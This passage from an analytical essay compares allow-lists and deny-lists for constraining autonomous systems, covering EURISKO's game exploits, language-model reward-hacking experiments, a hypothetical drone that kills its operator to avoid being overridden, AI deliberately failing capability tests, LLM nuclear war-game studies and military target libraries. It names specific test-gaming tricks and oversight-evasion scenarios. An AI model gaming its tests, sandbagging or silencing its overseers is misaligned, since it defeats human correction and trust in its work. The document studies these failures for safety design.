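The organisers then prohibited repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes two more rule changes. One outlawed a fighter that could carry itself into battle without a carrier. The other slowed a trick in which damaged ships swapped places with fresh warships that were officially serving as fuel tankers.

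In a draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) also proposed limiting ammunition and making a dice roll of 12 always hit a fighter. According to the draft, human players were looking for gaps too. Many had tried to get around a limit on pilots by using robot pilots, and designers were buying single weapons only to exploit a rule about damage.

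Lenat ran EURISKO on the 1982 rules. Most ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour. Another ship had massive weapons and almost no defence, and the opponent in the final resigned because of it without firing a shot. Lenat judged that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed. One loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself to avoid reducing the whole fleet's agility.

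The bans stopped the designs they described, but the second win shows that they left other ways to win. That win offers less support for the idea that the next strategy will closely resemble the last one, since a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships is nearly the opposite of a slow, armoured one. Some of the 1982 loopholes were created by the new rules, so they did not exist in 1981.

Lenat says that EURISKO mostly discovered quirks in the game and may have found little that applies to real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew, at 100.

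### Blocking exploits in language models

More recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If the scoring is faulty, the model may learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Researchers can test the argument fairly directly by blocking one fault and continuing the training, because training keeps reinforcing whatever still earns a reward.

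In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a language model to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The three known ways to cheat were submitting an object that passes any equality check, using a command that exits the program, and tampering with a file that configures the tests. By about step 180 of training, roughly 40 per cent of the model's solutions were hacks that passed the incomplete set but failed almost all the tests in the complete set.

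At that point the researchers made copies of the model. In three of them, they left a different exploit open in each, blocked the other two and continued training without telling the model. Sixty steps later, the open exploit accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks in each copy. The models used it in 61, 54 or 49 per cent of solutions, depending on which exploit was open. With all three open, hacking had levelled off at about 65 per cent. Closing two of the three exploits therefore reduced hacking much less than one might expect.

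The researchers began rewarding another copy of the model for passing the complete tests instead. Hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. When they brought the faulty tests back after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

Beigi and colleagues knew all three exploits and deliberately left one open, so their experiment does not show how often a model finds exploits that nobody anticipated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings with written regulations, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. One language model proposed strategies and another simulated the results. After each round, the researchers' system turned every successful loophole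 into a written prohibition and added it to the rules, so the first model was in effect training against a growing deny-list. Any later strategy that broke one of these prohibitions received no reward.

When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings based on real rules, the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. In the settings on drug patents and credit cards, later strategies often kept the same mechanism but adapted to the wording of the prohibitions, much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Most settings reached their highest scores early, however, so the later loopholes may have scored lower. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model still rediscovered most of the historical ones.

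Liu and colleagues also found that stronger search finds more loopholes, though not in every setting. In the 32 settings based on real rules, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had closed. The same model without training found 43 per cent when shown a growing list of prohibitions in the same way. In the fictional settings, sampling many answers from the untrained model found more than training did, at 61 per cent against 52. Language models simulated and judged all these results, which the researchers treat as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

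An open exploit can also go unused for some time. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained a model on maths problems, with another model as its judge. They made the judge accept every answer written outside the required box, but the model did not start exploiting this until step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A short test with a weak planner could therefore make a deny-list look safer than it is.

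The best evidence against this comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often language-model agents cheat on tasks that use software tools. Tightening the test environment cut the rate from 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Protecting the evaluation better reduced cheating most, and restricting which files the agents could reach had the second-largest effect. Restricting file access resembles an allow-list more than a list of forbidden tricks, because it blocks every action that needs the restricted files, including actions nobody has thought of. The result doesn't show whether the agents would find other ways to cheat if they trained further in the tightened environment.

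None of these experiments involved a weapon or a vehicle. They show that the pattern occurs in software, but they can't be used to estimate how often a military planner would follow it.

### Hamilton's drone

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about an AI drone sent to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In the society's account of the talk, quoted by Willison (2023), a human had the final say over each strike, but the AI had been trained to prefer destroying the sites. It treated the human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reports that Hamilton then described training the system by deducting points for attacking the operator. In his story, the drone responded by destroying the communication tower that the operator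 used to call off strikes.

None of this had happened, even in a simulation. The society added a correction on 2 June, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reprints. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and explained that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still thought the outcome plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

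The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates equivalence by effect well. Killing the operator and destroying the tower are very different acts, but both stop a refusal from reaching the drone. The patrol aircraft could get the same result without attacking anyone by flying behind a hill where its radio doesn't work. A commander who forbade attacks on operators, towers and antennas would still leave that route open.

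The story also depends on a default rule that lets the drone fire when it receives no message from its operator. If every strike needed fresh approval, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave the drone unable to fire. Requiring approval would therefore remove the incentive to silence the operator, without anyone having to list the ways to do it. As with the fire-support measures, though, it would also prevent an aircraft from firing if it lost its link by accident.

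### Learned prohibitions and predicted effects

People rarely read a prohibition as narrowly as these planners do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a machine could learn to read prohibitions more broadly too. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot treat these prohibitions as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. He also asks whether a robot given enough examples, such as not vacuuming the cat, could infer that it must not imprison small children. He leaves the question open, and in a later comment that appears to be his, he writes that he no longer really agrees with the post.

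Other commenters disagree about how well this would work. One argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the method fails badly when the wrong rule is the simpler one. Suppose the patrol aircraft learns from three forbidden targets: the substation, the pylon beside it and a transformer. "Do not strike electrical equipment" fits all three, and is probably easier to learn from camera images than "do not cut off the hospital". That rule would block the harmless strike on the spur but permit one on the gas pipeline that supplies the power station. The commander can read a written list, but she would have to test a learned rule to find out what it covers, and the planner may evaluate far more cases than she can test.

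She could instead forbid the effect with the entry "no action that cuts off the hospital's power". This covers the pylons, the pipeline and anything else nobody listed. But like the earlier ban on blasts that reach the hospital, it relies on prediction. The software would need information on where the line forks, whether the grid can reroute power and how long the hospital's generator can run.

If the software wrongly clears each harmful action with independent probability q, the chance that it clears at least one of n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An error rate of 2 per cent gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistake among 20 harmful actions, and 98 per cent among 200. The errors may not be independent, however. For instance, if the software places the fork in the wrong spot, it may misjudge a whole row of pylons. The planner also tends to select wrongly cleared strikes, because they often score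 higher than harmless ones.

A designer can lower q by having the aircraft reject any strike with even a small predicted chance of blacking out the hospital. It would then also reject some harmless strikes, perhaps including the one on the spur. She could go further and forbid every action whose effects the software cannot predict with confidence. The aircraft would then refuse unfamiliar actions by default, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIs should work within conservative categories of approved strategies.

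## Why a list of permitted actions fails in new situations

An allow-list would have protected the hospital's power line without naming it, but allow-lists also block helpful actions that nobody thought to include. Suppose the patrol aircraft is out of contact when it photographs mines drifting into a shipping lane, ten minutes ahead of a ferry. The aircraft could broadcast a warning on the open radio channel that ships listen to, but its list doesn't permit this because the drafters never expected a surveillance aircraft to talk to ferries. The best action on the list is to fly back into radio range and report, which takes eight minutes and leaves the operator two minutes to contact the ferry.

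### Two kinds of error

An allow-list can leave out an action that the situation calls for, or it can include one that does harm. In a situation s, the cost of a missing entry is

C(s) = V(best acceptable action in s) − V(best listed action in s)

where V is an action's value to the commander. If she values the broadcast at 100 and the flight back at 40, the missing entry costs 60. If the radio link were working, the operator could warn the ferry almost at once, so reporting might be worth 95 and the missing entry would cost only 5. On a patrol that meets no ferry, it costs nothing.

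Drafters have to consider how often this loss would occur. If one patrol in 200 meets a ferry in danger while out of contact, the missing entry causes an average loss of 0.3 per patrol. Adding "may broadcast on the open channel" also carries a risk, because enemy receivers could use the broadcast to locate the aircraft. If the planner would broadcast at the wrong moment on one patrol in 50, losing 20 each time, the new entry would cause an average loss of 0.4 per patrol, and the commander would do better without it. She could permit broadcasts only to warn a civilian vessel of danger, which would probably keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm, but she would have to foresee a case like the ferry's to write that condition.

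These frequencies can also change when the machine does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people usually decide what to delegate to an AI before they know which problems will come up, and that a system with greater reach encounters different problems than they would have. If a new fuel tank lets the aircraft patrol another 100 kilometres of coast, it may cross ferry routes that the list's drafters never considered.

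When several actions would have the same effect, an allow-list needs to include only one of the helpful ones, while a deny-list must include all of the harmful ones. Suppose the aircraft could save the ferry in five ways, such as broadcasting, dropping a flare or flying low across its bow. If the drafters have an even chance of listing each one, independently, the chance that they list none is only 3 per cent. However, drafters who never thought about ferries will probably miss all five, so 3 per cent is too low for a situation that is really new.

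Harmful actions often get onto the list because drafters write broad entries to avoid leaving out needed ones. To make sure the aircraft can jam any radar that threatens it, for example, they might write "the jammer may be used against radars", which also permits jamming the harbour radar that guides the ferry through fog. The loss from a harmful entry is the value of what the planner would have done without it, minus the value of what the planner does with it.

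### How much choice to give an agent

Economists study this trade-off as a delegation problem, in which a principal decides in advance which choices to permit, and an agent who knows more about the circumstances, but wants something different, picks one. The principal cannot pay the agent for good results. In Bengt Holmström's 1984 model, the choice is a single number, such as an amount to spend. He mostly considered permitted sets that form an unbroken range, and found that the principal should give a wider range to an agent whose interests are closer to the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek showed in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that a range is the best kind of set when interests are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise the best set may have gaps, and it may be that an agent with closer interests should get less freedom.

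*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies delegation theory to AI agents. In one example, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI can observe θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the action and θ. If the designer can only cap the action, the best cap is 1 − b for biases up to one half. With a bias of 0.25 and no cap, the AI always overshoots by 0.25, and the average loss is 0.0625. A cap of 0.75 cuts the average loss to about 0.042. A tighter cap would increase the loss at high values of θ by more than it reduced the loss at lower ones.

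The designer could also test the AI and set the cap according to the result. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable AI can fail a test on purpose, while a weak one cannot pass a hard test. If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing each system's capability and bias. If they are more biased, the designer would want to cap them more tightly, but they could avoid the tighter cap by failing the test on purpose. Testing then works no better than setting the same cap for every system.

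*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008; final version 2010) treats the options as separate projects instead of points on a scale, which fits the patrol aircraft better. Its original example was a regulator who can inspect the merger a firm proposes but never sees the mergers the firm passed over. Similarly, the commander can find out what the aircraft did, but not everything else it could have done.

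In the aircraft example, each available action has a score u for the planner and a value v for the commander. Before the flight, the commander decides which combinations of u and v to permit. The number of actions available on the day follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The planner takes the permitted action with the highest u. If no available action is permitted, the score and the value are both zero.

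She should permit an action only if v is at least some threshold r(u). Permitting every action with v above zero is best only if the planner never has more than one option. She loses very little by forbidding a high-scoring action that is worth almost nothing to her, and the planner may then choose another permitted action that is worth much more. In this version of the model, where she gives no weight to the planner's score for its own sake, the threshold rises with u, because a higher-scoring action can displace more alternatives.

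At the threshold, an action must be worth exactly what she would expect to get if the planner had to move to its next permitted option. Suppose u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v is spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of u. If u rises by a small amount du, there is a chance of μ × (1 − r)/2 × du that another permitted action lies in the gap and becomes the next option. On average that action is worth (1 + r)/2, which is (1 − r)/2 more than r. The threshold therefore rises at the rate

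r′(u) = μ(1 − r)²/4

and since it starts from r(0) = 0, the solution is

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu).

| Average number of available actions (μ) | Threshold when u = 0.5 | Threshold when u = 1 | Share of good actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 13% |

A good action here is one with v above zero. The more options the planner finds, the smaller the share the commander should permit. With 100 options available on average, she can forbid almost all of them and still expect the planner to find an excellent one among the rest.

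Armstrong and Vickers prove that, under fairly general conditions, the permitted share falls as the agent gets more options. In an exception they give, an agent usually has no options but occasionally has two. If it always gets one more, it will usually have exactly one, and the principal should then permit almost every good option. They also show that the permitted share rises with the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. In their numerical examples, it also rises when high values of u tend to come with high values of v. The commander should therefore give a longer list to a planner whose scores follow her own values closely.

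Some gaps in an allow-list are therefore deliberate. When μ is 4, the principal forbids an action with a score of 1 and a value of 0.4. If that turns out to be the only action available, she loses 0.4 by forbidding it, but she was still right to leave it off the list. Armstrong and Vickers stress that the principal must stick to the list, because she will be tempted to relax the rules whenever the agent reports that it has no permitted option. If the agent is an aircraft without a radio link, she can't relax the rules during the flight, even to correct a real mistake.

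The model does not explain gaps that come from oversight, because it assumes that the commander knows how u and v are distributed and can classify any action by those two numbers, even one that nobody has imagined. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how often each circumstance arises. Its principal minimises the largest regret, meaning the biggest shortfall from the best possible result in any circumstance. This suits unfamiliar situations better, but it does not cover the ferry, which nobody had thought of, because the principal still has to know which circumstances are possible.

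### Turner's list of permitted changes

In 2018 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed an allow-list of changes to the world rather than of actions. He wanted to prevent side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. Listing every bad side effect is hopeless, so he suggested permitting a few changes and penalising the rest.

Turner's agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is. If the agent breaks a vase, probability moves from "vase" to "broken pieces", and the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the amount that moved. Changes on the list carry no penalty, and the agent can learn the list from videos of acceptable behaviour. Entries have a direction, so permission to mend a vase doesn't include permission to break one. Turner also sketched a version that would place objects in a learned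 space of features and penalise each change by its distance from the nearest permitted change.

He tested the simpler version in 100 random grid worlds of up to five by five squares, where agents earned rewards for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. The agent with the list broke almost none, and it still completed every level when the simulated sensors were reasonably accurate. As sensor noise increased, it failed up to 10 of the 100 levels. This shows that the method can work when the important objects are few and easy to classify, conditions very different from those on a coastline.

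Commenters doubted that the allow-list would work in harder settings. One expected it to stop an agent from finding unforeseen solutions to complex tasks. Turner thought this relatively harmless if the agent could ask a person to approve new entries. He worried more that an intelligent agent would pursue its goal aggressively through the permitted changes or by exploiting technicalities in how it recognised objects.

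Another objection was that an allow-list needs too many entries. Letting an agent repaint a tile from any of 10 colours to any other takes 90 entries, one for each pair of old and new colours. The agent could instead generalise from a few examples, but an agent that controls traffic lights might then infer from permission to change red to green that it may also change green to red. Turner accepted that he did not see how to make an agent generalise reasonably in such cases. Someone drafting a military list must likewise either write many narrow entries or trust software to extend a few correctly.

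The most serious objection was that the agent would have a reason to restrain other people. Turner called such an agent "clingy". The penalty applies to any unlisted change the agent observes, whoever causes it. If friendly engineers start to build a bridge and "river to bridge" is not on the aircraft's list, the aircraft can avoid a penalty by stopping them. Turner noted that the easiest way to avoid penalties might be to put objects in some kind of protected stasis. One commenter suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner thought this would not be enough, because the penalty would still cover what people did in response to the agent.

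A list of the aircraft's own actions doesn't create this incentive, because the bridge builders cannot break a rule about what the aircraft does. But the aircraft can still cause harm through actions on the list, which is the problem Turner was trying to solve.

Later that year Turner switched to attainable utility preservation, a measure that needs no list of permitted changes. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In a note he later added to the whitelisting proposal, Turner rejected its treatment of rewards as goals, because he had come to see rewards mainly as signals that shape what a system learns. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest, but its objections still apply to any list of permitted effects.

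### Electronic-warfare threat libraries

Armed forces have long used a kind of allow-list in jamming. An aircraft's receiver measures a radar signal's frequency, pulse length, timing between pulses and scanning pattern, then compares them with a library of known radars. If they match an entry, the system applies the jamming technique stored for that radar. If the radar isn't in the library, the system has no tailored response. It may warn the pilot of an unknown signal, try a general technique such as noise, or mistake the radar for a known one and jam it badly.

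Identifying radars from a list of known signals worked well when a radar's circuits fixed its signals for years at a time. Modern digital radars can change their signals through software, and armed forces keep some settings, called war reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that opponents cannot record them. In 2022, US F-35 fighters flying near Ukraine detected a Russian-made air-defence system but failed to identify it. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, later said that the pilots knew from intelligence what it was, and that it may have been using a reserve mode the aircraft had not encountered before. An aircraft operating without a pilot could not have counted on that human knowledge.

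Adding an entry can take months, because someone has to record the new signal, engineers have to analyse it and design a countermeasure, and units have to load the update. The average number of signals without an entry is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the time it takes to add each entry. If an enemy introduces two new signals a month and each entry takes three months, about six signals will lack an entry at any time. If each entry took three days, the average would fall to 0.2. Faster updates shrink the gap, but an enemy can still hold back new signals until a war starts.

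The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began two programmes to shorten this delay. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, from 2010, aimed to develop systems that could learn in the field how to jam unfamiliar radio communications. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, from 2012, aimed to do the same for radars that change their signals. In the second programme, software would isolate an unknown radar's signal, estimate what the radar was doing, generate a countermeasure and use the radar's reaction to check whether the countermeasure was working.

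There is little public evidence of the results. In 2016 BAE Systems, one of the contractors, announced a $13.3 million award for a third phase of the radar programme. It said that its system had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, and that it planned to develop the software further for aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters. This is a contractor's description of a laboratory test, and as of 2026 the public record seems to contain no success rate against unfamiliar radars in flight. Armed forces have good reason to keep such figures secret, so their absence doesn't show that the programmes failed.

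An adaptive jammer also lacks some of the protection of a stored library. Engineers can check beforehand that a stored technique won't disrupt friendly radios or rescue frequencies, but a system that designs a new signal in flight needs some other limit. US forces already keep a joint restricted frequency list, which includes "taboo" frequencies that friendly units must never deliberately jam, such as international distress channels. That deny-list would matter more for a jammer that could generate any signal than for one with a few dozen stored techniques.

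### Menus that include nuclear strikes

A fixed menu can also contain actions that its drafters would not want a machine to take. In a 2024 study of how language models behave in simulated crises, Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations, each choosing from 27 actions that ranged from waiting to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have tested newer ones with similar menus.

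*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers ranking them by severity.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games reaching strategic nuclear war |
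|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Listing a safe action does not mean that a machine will use it. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, from a minimal one up to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

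Models given the same menu also behaved very differently in different scenarios. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline could have concluded that the nuclear options were fairly safe to leave on the list.

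Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose strategic nuclear war in only one of the three games where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The simulation sometimes replaces a choice with a more severe one to represent accidents and miscommunication, and it turned both of these choices into full nuclear war. A menu without strategic nuclear war would have blocked Gemini's choice, but it would not have stopped the accidents unless it also limited what could happen after a choice.

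These were games with imaginary states, so the percentages don't predict how often a model would recommend a real nuclear strike. The options offered also affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose between using nuclear force, threatening it, using or threatening conventional force, and not escalating. In one scenario, China has used conventional strikes to halve the US nuclear arsenal. A sample answer rejects a nuclear strike as disproportionate and chooses a nuclear threat instead. That answer would have been impossible if the only options had been a nuclear strike and no response.

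Drafters also cannot rely on a model to refuse the worst entries. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. In the game, two imaginary nations choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons), and a nation must publicly arm its weapons at level 9 before it can launch. Only one nation has nuclear weapons. The other's options stop at level 8, so no wording of the question could lead the model to launch on that nation's behalf.

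## Target libraries and no-strike lists

A target library is a stored set of profiles of the targets a weapon may engage. It works as an allow-list because the weapon does not engage anything that matches none of the profiles. A no-strike list is a deny-list, a register of objects protected from attack. An autonomous weapon usually carries its library on board, while headquarters staff usually keep the no-strike list and check planned attacks against it.

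### From signal to engagement

Suppose the patrol aircraft picks up pulses from a radar on the shore. Its software measures the signal's features, then scores how well they match each profile in the library. If a score passes a set threshold and the aircraft is within its permitted area and hours, it attacks.

A simple way to score a match is to divide the difference between each measured feature and its stored value by a tolerance, then square the results and add them up. A lower total means a closer match. Suppose a hostile radar's profile has a frequency of 3,000 megahertz with a tolerance of 10, a gap between pulses of 1,000 microseconds with a tolerance of 5, and a pulse length of 2 microseconds with a tolerance of 0.1. A signal at 3,010 megahertz, with gaps of 1,005 microseconds and pulses of 2.1, is one tolerance away on each feature, so it scores 3. If the threshold is 9, the aircraft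 counts it as a match. A ship's navigation radar with the same timings but a frequency of 3,050 megahertz scores at least 25, so the aircraft ignores it. If the programmers raised the threshold to 30 to catch worn or badly tuned hostile radars, the ship could become a target.

Changing the threshold to miss fewer targets therefore means selecting more wrong ones, and vice versa. In this invented example, the aircraft searches a coast with 10 hostile radars and 200 other transmitters.

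| Threshold | Hostile radars matched | Other transmitters matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Strict | 7 | 0.2 | 3% |

The share of wrong matches also depends on how many other transmitters are nearby. In a busy strait with 2,000 of them, the same aircraft and library would wrongly match 20 at the medium threshold, and 69 per cent of all matches would be wrong.

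The law does not provide an agreed number for the threshold. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares what national military manuals require before an attack. Norway's requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, those of France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain's gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a belief held in good faith. Sari, a professor of international law, thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. The medium threshold would meet Norway's test on the quiet coast but not in the busy strait, where fewer than a third of its matches would be right.

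### Appearance and lawfulness

Even a perfect match shows only that an object has the stored appearance. A 2019 discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, distinguishes a weapon's target profile from its intended target set, the things its designers want it to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under more than about 10 kilograms. Its intended targets are enemy soldiers, but children, farm animals and cars also weigh more than that. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile because fewer things are that heavy, but a bus can set it off as easily as an army lorry.

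Designers can narrow a target profile by adding features, but the weapon may then miss real targets that look slightly unusual. They can also leave the profile broad and restrict where the weapon operates. Article 36 argues that a commander needs to know everything that falls within a profile, including things nobody means to attack. For example, if a weapon seeks the heat of vehicle engines, the commander has to know that civilian engines also match before she can judge the likely harm.

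More detailed profiles do not remove the difference between matching a library entry and being a lawful target. A tank whose crew has just surrendered looks much like one whose crew is still fighting. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so recognising the type of radar is not enough to identify which side it belongs to. Each library entry represents a legal judgement that someone made earlier about a type of object, and that judgement may not hold for the particular object the sensor detects.

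### Harpy, Brimstone and Saker Scout

Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, uses about the simplest kind of profile. According to the manufacturer's descriptions, which Sari summarises, it flies to a set area and circles while listening for radar emissions. It compares any emissions it detects with a stored database of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches. Harpy abandons the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

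Sari considers this a modest delegation to the machine because the emission that triggers the attack also defines the target category. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the signal is unique to the enemy. The manufacturer describes how Harpy is meant to work, but that description is not evidence of how often it selects the wrong radar in a crowded area.

Brimstone, a British missile made by MBDA, searches for vehicles instead. It sends out a short-wavelength radar beam and compares the reflections with stored signatures, which MBDA says lets it distinguish armoured vehicles from cars, buses and buildings. The crew can confine its search to a marked area. But the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to confirm each target, so the Royal Air Force added a laser mode that let the crew direct the missile to a particular vehicle. Much of Brimstone's reputation for accuracy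 comes from that mode, and so reflects how well the missile hits a target a person has chosen, not how well it tells tanks from buses.

Cameras allow a library to hold many more types. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and it told journalists that the drone had carried out some attacks without a human operator. No independent test of either claim appears to be public. Ukrainian drones more commonly use software that follows a target the pilot has picked, so that jamming in the last few hundred metres doesn't spoil the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that drones with this software hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. Those figures measure tracking, which needs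 no library, so they are weak evidence of how well drones recognise targets.

Profiles learned from pictures are also harder to inspect than a radar frequency. Rafael, the Israeli maker of the SPICE-250 guided bomb, claims that the weapon uses deep learning to learn a target's characteristics before a strike. Sari points out that such a system classifies objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two match. If the training pictures of missile launchers mostly showed them in forest clearings, the software could learn to identify launchers partly by the clearings. If a weapon could adjust its own profiles, it would begin to change the legal judgement instead of only applying it.

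### Objects the library does not know

Many image classifiers have to give every object one of the labels they were trained on. Suppose the patrol aircraft's classifier was trained only on tanks, lorries and missile launchers, and the aircraft's camera picks up a combine harvester. The software scores how strongly the evidence supports each label, then converts the three scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion depends only on the differences between the scores. A clear view of a tank might score 12 for tank and 8 for each of the other labels, which converts to 96 per cent tank. The harvester might score −5 for tank and −9 for each of the others, which also converts to 96 per cent tank, even though the evidence for every label was weak.

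The remedy is open-set recognition, which lets a classifier label an object "unknown". In one version, the software checks the highest raw score before converting it and rejects the object if that score is below a limit. With a limit of 5, it would accept the tank at 12 and reject the harvester at −5. Other versions measure how far an object lies from the training examples, or train the classifier on varied objects that belong to none of its classes.

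This turns the classifier into a proper allow-list, provided that the weapon holds fire on "unknown" and that unfamiliar objects really do score lower. In experiments published in 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues at Oxford tested the raw-score method on sets of very similar classes, such as models of aircraft. A familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one roughly nine times in ten when the unfamiliar class was easy to tell apart from the known ones, but only about eight times in ten when it was hard. In OpenOOD, a larger comparison of such methods from 2023, the methods were also much better at detecting images that have little in common with the training classes than images that closely resemble them.

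The objects that matter most for a weapon are those that closely resemble its targets. A harvester is fairly easy to reject, but a civilian lorry with the same chassis as a missile launcher is not. These experiments also used ordinary, mostly clear photographs, while a weapon's sensors may view a target through smoke, at an odd angle, for two seconds. Armed forces and manufacturers rarely publish error rates for fielded weapons, so outsiders don't know how much performance drops in combat.

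An aircraft that rejects unknown objects will also ignore a new type of enemy launcher that is absent from all training data, which is the usual drawback of an allow-list.

### Decoys

An enemy can also build decoys that match entries in the target library. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had made wooden replicas of its American rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the replicas after its drones spotted them. Open-set recognition gives little protection against a good decoy, because the decoy is designed to look like a known target.

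Suppose 5 real launchers and 15 decoys stand along the coast, and the aircraft's software accepts every real launcher and half of the decoys. On average, it will accept 12.5 objects, 60 per cent of them decoys. If a match also required a second sensor to detect engine heat, and only one decoy in ten had a heater, the expected number of decoys accepted would fall from 7.5 to 0.75. The enemy could reduce this benefit by fitting more decoys with heaters. Each added condition also gives the enemy another way to hide a real launcher, for instance by leaving its engine cold.

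An enemy who knows just one feature that the profile requires can also hide by removing it. The crew of a hostile radar can hide from Harpy by switching the radar off, but this leaves their air defences blind for a while, which may be all the attacker wanted. Crews in Ukraine have welded metal cages and sheds over their tanks to stop drones, and these also change the tanks' outline on camera.

Decoys waste weapons, and can endanger civilians if the enemy puts them near houses. The ICRC argues that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must understand how it reacts to spoofing and other deception in order to know what it may strike. Publishing a weapon's target profiles would help outsiders check them, but would also show the enemy how to build decoys, so such checks are likely to stay secret.

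### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Iraq war provides the clearest evidence of the harm a broad target profile can do. US Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft there, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. They were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, so their permitted targets were all missiles. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, because their software had labelled the aircraft as missiles.

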